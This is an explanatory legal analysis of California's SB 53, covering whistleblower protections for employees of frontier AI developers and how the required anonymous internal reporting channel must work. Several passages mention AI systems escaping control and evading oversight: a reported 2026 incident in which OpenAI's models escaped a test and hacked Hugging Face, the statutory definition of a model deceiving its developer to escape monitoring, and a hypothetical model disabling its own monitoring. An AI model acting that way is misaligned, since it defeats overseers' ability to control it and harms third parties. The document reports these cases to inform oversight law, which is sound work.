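# Whistleblower protections and anonymous internal reporting at frontier AI developers under California's SB 53

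## Background: what SB 53 added for employees who report AI risks

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the Act deals with documents that AI developers must publish or send to the state. A shorter part, now sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the California Labor Code, bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires the largest developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

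California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

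### Why the law relies on insiders

The Act requires each of the largest developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten subjects, but the company decides the substance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

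Suppose a company commits in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, then cuts one of those tests short. The public sees the framework and a summary of the results. The people who ran the test, and perhaps a few managers, know it was cut short. A regulator would need one of them to report it, or some other reason to investigate.

In July 2025, the draft of SB 53 still required annual third-party audits of each developer's compliance with its own safety protocols, starting in 2030. The Legislature removed this requirement in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concluded that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state Attorney General. Such media reports often begin with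 an insider too.

This dependence is greatest for models that a company uses internally before releasing them, or never releases. For those, the developer sends the state a summary of its risk assessments, which the Act exempts from public records requests. Outside evaluators sometimes test models, but the Act only requires a developer to describe its approach to using these evaluators.

Whistleblowers cannot make up for a vague framework, though, because it is harder for them to show that the company broke a loose commitment. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

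### Section 1102.5 and the gap it left

California already had a whistleblower law covering every industry. The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), in the version that applied before SB 53, forbids employers to adopt rules that stop employees from reporting a breach of law. It also forbids retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other punishment) against an employee who reports one, or who the employer believes may do so. The employee can report to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry. The employee is protected even if the report proves wrong, as long as they had "reasonable cause to believe" it. An employer who retaliates is liable to the employee for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to other remedies.

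The section does not apply to employer policies that implement the confidentiality of trade secret information, or to employers' actions against employees who violate that confidentiality. This exception matters at AI companies because much of what their employees know is secret.

A bigger difficulty is that section 1102.5 protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. Before 2026, almost no law governed how AI developers handled catastrophic risk. An employee who thought that a model was about to be released without proper testing could therefore have been right about the danger and still have had no protection for telling the Attorney General, unless the facts also fitted some other statute, such as one against misleading consumers or investors. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections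 in SB 53* contrasts this with New York, where the law also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It adds that section 1102.5 does not cover contractors, on whom AI companies frequently rely for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

### The Right to Warn letter

AI company staff made the same complaint publicly on 4 June 2024 in a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen current and former employees signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

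The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Governments can compel little of that information, they said, so current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stop those employees from speaking to anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower protections do not help, the signatories wrote, "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

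They asked companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and no use of employees' vested financial benefits to punish such criticism
- a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation
- a culture in which staff can raise risk concerns openly, including in public, so long as they protect trade secrets
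- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

OpenAI, which had recently backed away from exit agreements that threatened departing employees' equity, replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a board-led safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. A company-run hotline fell short of the second principle, under which concerns would also reach regulators and an outside body.

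How much the letter changed the law is hard to measure. In a joint letter opposing federal preemption of state AI laws, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups cited the earlier letter as evidence of the barriers insiders face, and credited insiders with helping to advance state safeguards. SB 53 addressed the earlier letter's central complaint about lawful risks. Its anonymous channel resembles a weaker version of the letter's second principle, since reports go only to the company, and the Act contains nothing like the fourth principle.

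### How the bill changed

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. SB 1047 would have created a state board for frontier models, required independent audits and exposed developers to penalties tied to the cost of training. The bill's text would also have protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a developer was out of compliance or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Proposals to protect reports about danger as well as illegality therefore predate SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting among other things that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and convened a working group of academics and policy experts to advise on a replacement.

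Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a statement of intent, without waiting for the group. By 27 February it had become a short bill on a public computing cluster and whistleblowers. The February text defined "employee" to include corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors who worked on assessing or managing risk. It would have required every developer that used more than $100 million of computing for a single model to run an anonymous reporting channel.

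In its June 2025 report, the working group gave a reason to go beyond section 1102.5. The group observed, as quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, that a company might release a model without following its own safety policy, which could plainly create a risk without violating any existing law. It suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of good-faith reports. On 9 July, Wiener added transparency duties to the bill based on the group's recommendations, announcing them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

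The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected that the whistleblower provisions rewrote a robust law for one industry. These business groups said existing protections deliberately apply to illegal acts so that everyone knows what qualifies, whereas researchers can honestly disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger". The second objection has some force, and the ambiguity is also a problem for employees, who may stay silent if they cannot tell whether a danger qualifies. But the groups' claim that existing law already covered AI safety did not address the working group's example, in which nobody breaks a law.

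The decisive amendments came on 5 September 2025, days before the final votes, and the Assembly committee lists them as concessions to the bill's opponents. They dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee noted that this last change leaves outside red-teamers and auditors, whose job is often to find the dangers in question, without protection under the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought.

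Some changes between the February bill and the enacted Act broadened the protections. The threshold for harm fell from more than 100 people to more than 50. The February bill banned rules, regulations and policies that stop employees from reporting, and the Act also bans contracts that do so. The Act also protects reports to an employee's own superior, which the February bill did not mention. But the protected group narrowed from employees in general to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

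In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Wiener considered this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

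### What the Act requires of developers

Employees can now report a breach of any of the transparency duties as a violation of law. A large developer must publish its framework, comply with it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, and a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from a loss of control or from theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a model that deceives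 its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

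SB 53 therefore narrows the old gap in two ways. It makes a company's promises legally binding, so section 1102.5 applies when any employee reports a broken one. It also protects covered employees who report catastrophic danger, even when no law has been broken.

### Which companies the law binds

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can exceed the threshold by continuing to train an older model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

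The Act does not require developers to disclose how much computing they used, or any agency to list the companies it covers. Outside counts are therefore estimates, and they disagree. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that as of 26 January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and that only OpenAI was a large one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the number at five to eight companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also stated that no current model came near the computing threshold, which contradicts the Institute and is hard to reconcile with its own list.

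The Institute's count is better read as a minimum. Since December 2025, Anthropic has described itself as a frontier AI developer and published a framework for SB 53, which only large developers must do. Its 2025 revenue was in the billions of dollars. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This is weaker evidence, since they may have done so because of the European rules. However, Google and Meta exceed the law's revenue threshold, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* had projected about ten models above 10^26 operations by 2026.

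xAI's exclusion from the large group looks doubtful too. The company merged with the social network X in March 2025, and X's revenue is well above $500 million a year. The law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, suggests that affiliates could even include major investors, though under the Act's definition an investor would need to control the developer or share a controlling owner with it.

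On this evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic are large frontier developers, and Google, Meta and xAI very probably are. The status of Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA is uncertain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Amazon and NVIDIA among the twelve companies with published safety policies, but a company can write such a policy without having trained a model of the required size. The definitions may also change. The California Department of Technology invited comments on them until 1 June 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and it must submit its first recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027.

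The whistleblower duties a company owes its employees depend on the company's category. Employees of a developer below the computing threshold are protected only by section 1102.5, which still applies to employers generally.

| Duty under SB 53 | Labor Code | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to prevent covered employees from making protected reports, whether by rule, policy or contract | 1107.1(a) | Yes | Yes |
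| Not to retaliate against covered employees for those reports | 1107.1(a) | Yes | Yes |
| Not to enter into contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports protected by section 1102.5 | 1107.1(b) | Yes | Yes |
| To give covered employees clear notice of their rights | 1107.1(d) | Yes | Yes |
| To provide an anonymous internal reporting process | 1107.1(e)(1) | No | Yes |
| To update the person who reported every month | 1107.1(e)(1) | No | Yes |
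| To share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any whom the report accuses | 1107.1(e)(2) | No | Yes |

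## Who is protected, for which concerns, and when reporting to whom

Section 1107.1(a) of the Labor Code protects a report only if it meets four conditions, which concern who makes the report, its subject, what that person has reason to believe, and who receives it. An employee whose report fails one of these conditions may still be protected by section 1102.5, the older law for all industries, but only when reporting a breach of law.

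| | Section 1107.1(a) | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A covered employee of a frontier developer | Any employee |
| Subject | A danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency duties | A breach of any federal or state statute, or of any federal, state or local rule |
| Belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe |
| Recipient | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority over the issue | Any government or law enforcement agency, a superior, another employee with authority over the issue, or a public body holding an inquiry |

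### Covered employees

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Critical safety incidents are the four kinds of incident that developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services: harm from a catastrophic risk, injury from a loss of control, tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and deception by a model outside a test designed to provoke it.

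The Labor Code defines critical safety incidents more broadly. Under the reporting duty, stolen weights count only if someone dies or is hurt, but under the Labor Code, property damage or loss is enough. The Labor Code list also applies to any "foundation model", a general-purpose model trained on broad data, while the reporting duty covers only frontier models above the computing threshold. Senator Wiener told legislators in September 2025 that the whistleblower protections would apply to smaller models as well, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). But the employer must still be a frontier developer, so staff at a company that has trained only smaller models are not covered.

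It is unclear how many people at a frontier developer are "responsible" for these risks. The Institute for Law & AI describes a broad reading that covers anyone with some responsibility for information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risk. The Institute thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

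The wording favours the broad reading. An employee need only assess, manage or address the risk, and the mention of property loss would make little sense if the Legislature had only the safety team in mind. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), also directs courts to construe the Act liberally. A developer would reply that earlier drafts covered employees generally and that the Legislature deliberately chose narrower words. Even on the broad reading, a recruiter or an engineer who maintains the billing system is not covered. It is unclear whether an engineer who trains models but has no assigned safety duties is covered.

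Developers must decide which employees are covered because they have to notify those employees of their rights. Receiving a notice is useful evidence that an employee is covered, but someone who has not received one may still be covered, since the definition depends on the person's work. The Institute also notes that the Labor Code governs only employment under California law, which may exclude a company's staff in London or New York.

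### Contractors and outside evaluators

The September 2025 amendments removed contractors from the protections, but a company cannot make an employee a contractor just by calling them one. California's *Labor Code section 2775* presumes, for the whole Code, that a person paid for work is an employee. To rebut this, the hiring company must prove that the worker is free from its control and direction, does work outside the usual course of its business, and has an independently established trade of the same kind. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5* calls this the "ABC test". Some occupations and business-to-business contracts are exempt from the test.

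Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, suggest that a good lawyer could argue that the Act covers certain contractors. The Institute thinks the argument could be made for someone who works full-time for a single company on a long contract. Greenberg Traurig, in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, advises developers to review their contracts with service providers, given California's expansive definitions of "employee" and its rules on joint employers.

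Agency workers are somewhat better protected under the older law, section 1102.5. It defines "employer" to include a "client employer", broadly a business that uses workers from a labour contractor in its ordinary operations. An agency worker at an AI company could therefore be protected for reporting a breach of law. Section 1107.1 has no matching clause, so protection is less secure for an agency worker who reports a danger that does not involve a breach of law.

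The staff of an independent evaluation organisation are worse off, because they work for the evaluator, not the developer. The developer can end the evaluator's contract without retaliating against any of its own employees. Ganz and Koch point out that nondisclosure agreements can also stop evaluators from taking an ignored concern to the developer's board, a regulator or the public. They consider evaluators best placed to oversee models because evaluators do not share the developer's conflicts of interest.

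### Danger from a catastrophic risk

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" if it stems from a catastrophic risk that the developer has created. Each element of the definition of catastrophic risk excludes some serious dangers.

The threshold of more than 50 people counts the dead and the seriously injured together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries appear to be enough. A fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion threshold for property. If a model stole $2 billion on its own initiative, the theft would meet the definition of catastrophic risk, but a developer could argue that a purely financial loss did not endanger public health or safety.

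All this harm must come from a single incident. The Institute says that a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times might not qualify. It also calls the casualty threshold unprecedented and notes that New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

The Act also limits how the model can cause the harm. Expert-level help with a weapon counts even when a human is in charge, but a cyberattack or crime counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Using a model to make a nerve agent therefore falls within the definition, but directing one through an attack on a power grid probably does not, even if many people die. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the March 2025 draft was broader because it covered cyberattacks without this limit and had no single-incident rule.

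The Act does not cover risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute, or lawful activity of the federal government. The second exclusion changes little, since the basic definition already requires a material contribution. The third is more contentious. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that lawful federal activity can be dangerous too, and cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. This exclusion could matter at companies that supply AI to the military, though an employee could argue that a defect in the developer's own model is a separate risk.

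Section 1107.1(a) of the Act protects covered employees who warn of a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, as well as those who report legal breaches that have harmed nobody. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* makes a common but mistaken criticism that, outside the catastrophic scenario, employees can raise safety issues only after injury or death. It bases this on the list of critical safety incidents, most of which do require actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

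There is still a gap between the two lists. A covered employee's job may be to prevent a loss of control that could kill five people. If that employee warns that such an incident is likely, section 1107.1 protects them only if the danger is also catastrophic or the company has broken the law.

### Breaches of SB 53

Reporting a breach of the Act is often easier because the employee does not have to estimate casualties. If a large developer skips a test it promised in its framework, the employee can report that regardless of what the result would have been. The same applies if the developer fails to publish a required document or send one to the state.

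Employees can also report breaches of the ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own frameworks. It does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The Institute regards this as a significant gain because the law now protects employees who correct their company's safety claims, provided they do so to the authorities and not in public.

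Any employee can report breaches of SB 53 under section 1102.5, and section 1107.1(j) expressly preserves that right for employees who are not covered. The older law is also more generous than SB 53, because it protects employees who refuse to take part in a breach, employees whom the company merely suspects of reporting, and family members of a person who reports. The Institute criticises SB 53 for leaving family members out, a particular worry in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. That criticism applies fully to reports of danger that don't allege a breach of law, but section 1102.5 forbids an employer to punish an employee because a relative reported a breach.

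### What the employee must believe

An employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or a breach. In practice, the known facts must reasonably support that belief.

Section 1102.5 uses the same phrase, and a recent decision under it protected an employee who had misread the law. The employee, Contreras, read some official guidance, concluded that the employer, Green Thumb, was violating the Equal Pay Act, and brought the material to work to raise the issue with human resources. Green Thumb sent Contreras home and later ended Contreras's employment. A jury found for Contreras, but the trial judge overturned the whistleblower verdict because of the misreading. The Court of Appeal restored it, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2025). Plaintiff Magazine (2026) describes the ruling as depending on whether Contreras had reasonable cause, despite the misunderstanding.

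Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that a risk is foreseeable and material and would cause the required amount of damage, but they do not have to prove it. The Institute considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers, and it makes some criticism of SB 53 look overstated. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need a crystal ball to prove that a risk would cause that much damage. Luskin similarly says that whistleblowers would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material.

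The critics are right that reasonable grounds are harder to establish for a forecast than for a past event. Contreras was wrong about a statute, but it is harder for a court to judge whether a researcher could reasonably expect 60 casualties rather than 20 when experts disagree about the danger. Some of the best evidence may come from the company. A large developer's framework must set out how it identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so an employee who can show that a model crossed the company's own threshold has a much stronger case.

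The standard is lower for using the anonymous channel, which large developers must open to any covered employee who believes "in good faith" that there is a danger or a breach. Good faith requires honesty, but not reasonable grounds. Suppose a new safety team member hears a rumour that a model has been disabling its own monitoring, believes it, and reports it anonymously without checking any logs. The employee may use the channel, but the Institute notes that if managers work out who sent the report and dismiss them, they may have no retaliation claim under section 1107.1(a). Section 1102.5 would not help either, because it also requires reasonable cause.

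This mismatch was already in the March 2025 draft, so the final amendments did not introduce it. A low threshold for internal reports makes sense because a company should want to hear about a problem while it is still only a suspicion, but it means that the people with the earliest and weakest evidence have only anonymity to protect them.

### Who can receive the report

Section 1107.1(a) protects reports to four recipients:

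- the Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the covered employee
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the issue

The employee can choose among these recipients and need not try the company first. Luskin questions whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The distinction hardly matters, because the federal Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway.

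It is less clear whether the Act protects reports to members of Congress. The Act does not define "federal authority", and both Luskin and the Institute doubt that the phrase includes individual legislators. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, expressly names members of Congress. An employee who testifies at a congressional hearing about a breach of law is more clearly protected by section 1102.5, which covers testimony to a public body holding an inquiry.

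The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, although developers must send it their incident reports. As the Institute points out, section 1102.5 still protects employees who report breaches of law to the Office, because it is a government agency. An employee who wants to report a danger that doesn't involve a breach can go to the Attorney General instead. The list also omits foreign regulators, including the European Union's AI Office, which has its own whistleblowing channel.

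The list also omits journalists, the public and outside evaluators. The Institute notes that the Act does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The omission of evaluators is relevant to the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026.

Inside the company, SB 53 protects a report to a colleague who is not the employee's superior only if that colleague is a covered employee with authority over the issue. A company lawyer or human resources officer may have that authority but not be a covered employee, because they are not responsible for critical safety incidents. Section 1102.5 protects reports to any employee with authority to investigate, but only reports about breaches of law. Posting to a company-wide message board is riskier still, since most readers have no authority over the issue.

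Section 1102.5 protects a report whether or not making it is part of the employee's job, but section 1107.1 has no such provision. A developer might therefore argue that a safety researcher's ordinary risk memo to a manager is not a protected disclosure. The argument looks weak because covered employees are by definition people who deal with such risks at work, and accepting it would remove protection from many of the reports they are most likely to make.

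### Five invented cases

A freelance red-teamer finds that a new model gives expert-level instructions for spreading a pathogen. The developer ignores the finding, the red-teamer sends the test transcripts to the Attorney General, and the developer ends the contract. The subject, belief and recipient all meet the law's requirements, so the case depends on whether the red-teamer is legally an employee. Someone who spent a year testing models under the developer's daily direction would have a good argument under the ABC test, and a stronger one than a specialist who has several clients and controls their own methods.

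In a hypothetical case, a security engineer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of the company's leading model. Nobody has been hurt, and a manager decides not to tell the state. The engineer reports the company to the Attorney General for failing to disclose a critical safety incident. On the broad reading, the engineer is a covered employee, but the company has not broken the reporting rule, because the rule covers such a theft only if it results in death or injury. The engineer may still have had reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rule, as Contreras did. The engineer would be safer reporting any breach of the security commitments in the company's framework, or the danger that the intruder could use the model to build a weapon.

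Suppose a safety researcher tells a federal agency that they fear a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that kills 40 people. Forty deaths alone are below the threshold, but such an attack would probably injure many more people, and 11 serious injuries would bring the total to 51. The researcher should estimate and record the likely injuries too. If the total would stay at 40, the report is protected only if it also reveals a breach of law, such as a skipped test that the framework required.

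A marketing manager with no safety duties learns that the company's announcement of a new model falsely described its biological weapons testing as complete. The manager is not a covered employee under SB 53, but can report the false statement to the Attorney General under section 1102.5. If the announcement had been accurate and the manager only thought the model was dangerous, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would apply.

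An alignment researcher with strong evidence of a catastrophic danger might send the same file to the Attorney General, a member of Congress and a journalist. The Act protects the report to the Attorney General, may protect the one to the member of Congress, and does not protect the one to the journalist. If the company then dismisses the researcher, it will probably give the disclosure to the journalist as its reason.

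### The case for a narrow scope

The Institute sees one advantage in allowing only covered employees to report dangers. These employees are likely to understand the risks best, so their reports should be better informed. The Attorney General's office would also not have to sort through concerns from people who have never seen test results.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly against companies. He said the sponsors also took seriously the companies' worries about trade secrets. The newsletter post *More on SB 53*, written before the final vote, calls the protections a "layoff shield" because a covered employee facing dismissal could file a weak claim and ask a court to freeze the decision for months. If that is right, covering more people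 would allow more employees to try to delay their dismissal this way.

Critics answer that the law excludes too many people with relevant knowledge. Luskin says it leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees outside the covered roles, and prefers the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. That bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would not require the reported risk to meet a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the governor's working group had also recommended protecting contractors and third parties. Luskin expects companies to exploit each qualification in SB 53 in court, which would make claims slow and expensive even for employees who eventually win.

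The argument about expertise justifies leaving out the recruiter, but not the contract red-teamer, who may know more about a model's dangers than most permanent staff. The argument about secrets is also weaker than it looks, because every protected recipient is either inside the company or part of government, and the Act exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Limiting the recipients therefore already does much to keep secrets from the public. The concern about abusive claims is a better reason for some limit on who can sue, although it would apply equally to a dishonest member of the safety team.

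## How the anonymous internal channel must work

Section 1107.1(e) of the Labor Code requires every large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The subdivision is a few sentences long and leaves most of the design to the company. A hypothetical report helps show what the company must do at each stage and what it can decide.

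In its framework, a large developer promises to test every model on 200 tasks before release to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. In June the company releases a model after running only 60 of the tasks. An employee who worked on the test believes the company has violated its framework, but does not want the manager who stopped the test to know who complained.

### Notice of rights

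The employee first has to know that the channel exists. Section 1107.1(d) requires every frontier developer, large or not, to give covered employees clear notice of their rights and responsibilities. The California Legislature listed two ways of doing this:

- The company displays a notice at all times in every workplace it maintains, gives new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically sends one to those who work remotely.
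- At least once a year, the company sends each covered employee a written notice and makes sure that all of them receive and acknowledge it.

The word "including" comes before the two options, a poster and an annual notice, so another method might also satisfy the duty, but using one of the two is less risky. A poster also reaches people the company does not regard as covered. An annual notice gives better proof that each person received it, but the company must first list its covered employees, and that list also names the people most likely to have written any anonymous report.

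The Act requires the notice to cover employees' rights under the section but specifies no other contents. Because the section includes the right to an anonymous channel, a large developer's notice should explain how to use the channel.

### Sending a report without a name

The employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel. The Act does not prescribe a medium, such as a web form or telephone line, but a form that requires a company login would be hard to reconcile with the word "anonymously".

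Only covered employees have a right to use the channel. The Institute for Law & AI argues that section 1102.5 would also protect any other employee who used the channel to report a breach of law, because the people receiving the reports have authority to investigate. If companies let other employees use it, covered employees would benefit too, because the author of a report is harder to identify when more people could have written it.

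### Updating someone the company cannot name

The company must update the employee every month without knowing who they are. Hotlines in other industries do this with a numbered mailbox. When the employee submits a report, the system issues a case number and a passcode. The investigator posts questions and updates under that number, and the employee logs in to read them and reply. For *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) tested hotlines at nearly 250 American companies by submitting reports online and returning about two weeks later to collect the replies.

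Alternatively, an outside firm can take the report by telephone or online, pass the text to the company and relay messages in both directions. The company then never hears the employee's voice or handles the connection. More than 90% of the companies that Soltes tested used an outside firm for their hotline. But in a survey reported in *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, 41% of organisations ran their programme entirely in-house, 11% left it entirely to a third party, and 54% used a third party for at least some of the work. SB 53 calls for an "internal" process, but a relay service probably qualifies because the information still goes to the developer.

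A mailbox works only if the employee checks it, and most anonymous reporters never return. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotline systems, and the data come from its customers. At the median organisation, reporters followed up at least once on only 31% of anonymous reports, up from 26% the year before. A developer that posts its update each month has probably done its duty whether or not anyone reads it. An investigator's question may also go unanswered, which can end an inquiry that could have continued with one more detail.

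### The investigation and the monthly updates

If the employee reports the shortened test on 10 June, the first update is due by about 10 July and the second by about 10 August. Each must cover the status of the investigation and the actions the company has taken in response.

SB 53 requires the developer to describe the actions it took in response to a report, which goes beyond common practice. Soltes found that companies often withhold this information out of concern for privacy and litigation, and that several said so explicitly. The Act does not specify how much detail the developer must give. "We have run the remaining 140 tasks" would be far more useful to the employee than "we have reviewed our testing procedures", but the company could argue that either is enough.

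The Act requires updates on "the status" of an investigation, which implies that there is one, but it does not expressly order the company to investigate. It also sets no deadline for finishing, so a company could send the employee the same message every month saying that its review continues. The employee could argue that such a process is not reasonable. They could also take the messages as a sign that the internal route has failed and go to the Attorney General, which they were free to do from the start.

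The median organisation in the NAVEX data took 28 days to close a case in 2025, a week longer than in 2024. At that pace, many reports would be closed before the first monthly update fell due. But many of those cases concern workplace behaviour, which is usually quicker to investigate than whether a model can help make a pathogen. Anonymity may also slow investigations, since NAVEX observes that investigations of named reports are generally shorter.

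### Quarterly reports to officers and directors

At least once each quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. The Institute for Law & AI values this as a check on the channel, because the board can see what employees are worried about and how managers have responded. In the invented case, the directors would learn that the company released a model with 140 tasks undone, even if the manager responsible didn't want them to know.

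The officers and directors might learn of the report late. If the company last shared reports with them in May, it could wait until 30 September and still meet the requirement to share them once each quarter. By then the model would have been in use for more than three months. The Act has no faster procedure for urgent reports.

The phrase "disclosures and responses" suggests that directors should receive the reports themselves, although a company might send them a summary. Full reports would allow better oversight but would also reach more people who might recognise the author.

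If a covered employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share reports quarterly "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director". Read literally, this exception releases the company from its duty to show the accused person the report, but does not forbid the company from showing it. A court could treat the exception as a ban, since the Legislature asked courts to construe the Act liberally and the exception would otherwise protect nobody. The exception also covers only the quarterly sharing. If the employee accuses the chief scientist, no express rule stops the chief scientist from supervising the investigation, or a loyal deputy from passing on the report's contents.

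### What the Act leaves open

Several decisions that affect whether employees will trust the channel are left to the company:

- what makes the process "reasonable", a word that the Act does not define
- who receives and investigates reports, and whether that person must be independent of the people accused
- whether the company's own lawyers may run the channel
- how long an investigation may last
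- what records the company must keep
- whether the company may try to find out who sent a report

No agency has to approve or test a channel. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for lawyers who advise developers, recommends trained staff, confidentiality and detailed logs of complaints and investigations. These precautions are sensible, but section 1107.1(e) does not list any of them.

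The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees may not report to in-house lawyers, who owe their duty to the company rather than the employee. It has the same concern about any executive who could become the subject of a report. CEB also advises lawyers to consider legal privilege when they preserve investigation material. Privilege can keep a lawyer's confidential communications with a client out of a later lawsuit, including one brought by the employee whose report started the investigation. Lawyers are, however, well placed to judge whether the company has broken the Act. A conflict of interest is a more serious problem, for example if the lawyer who approved a public statement about the biological weapons test then investigates whether it was false.

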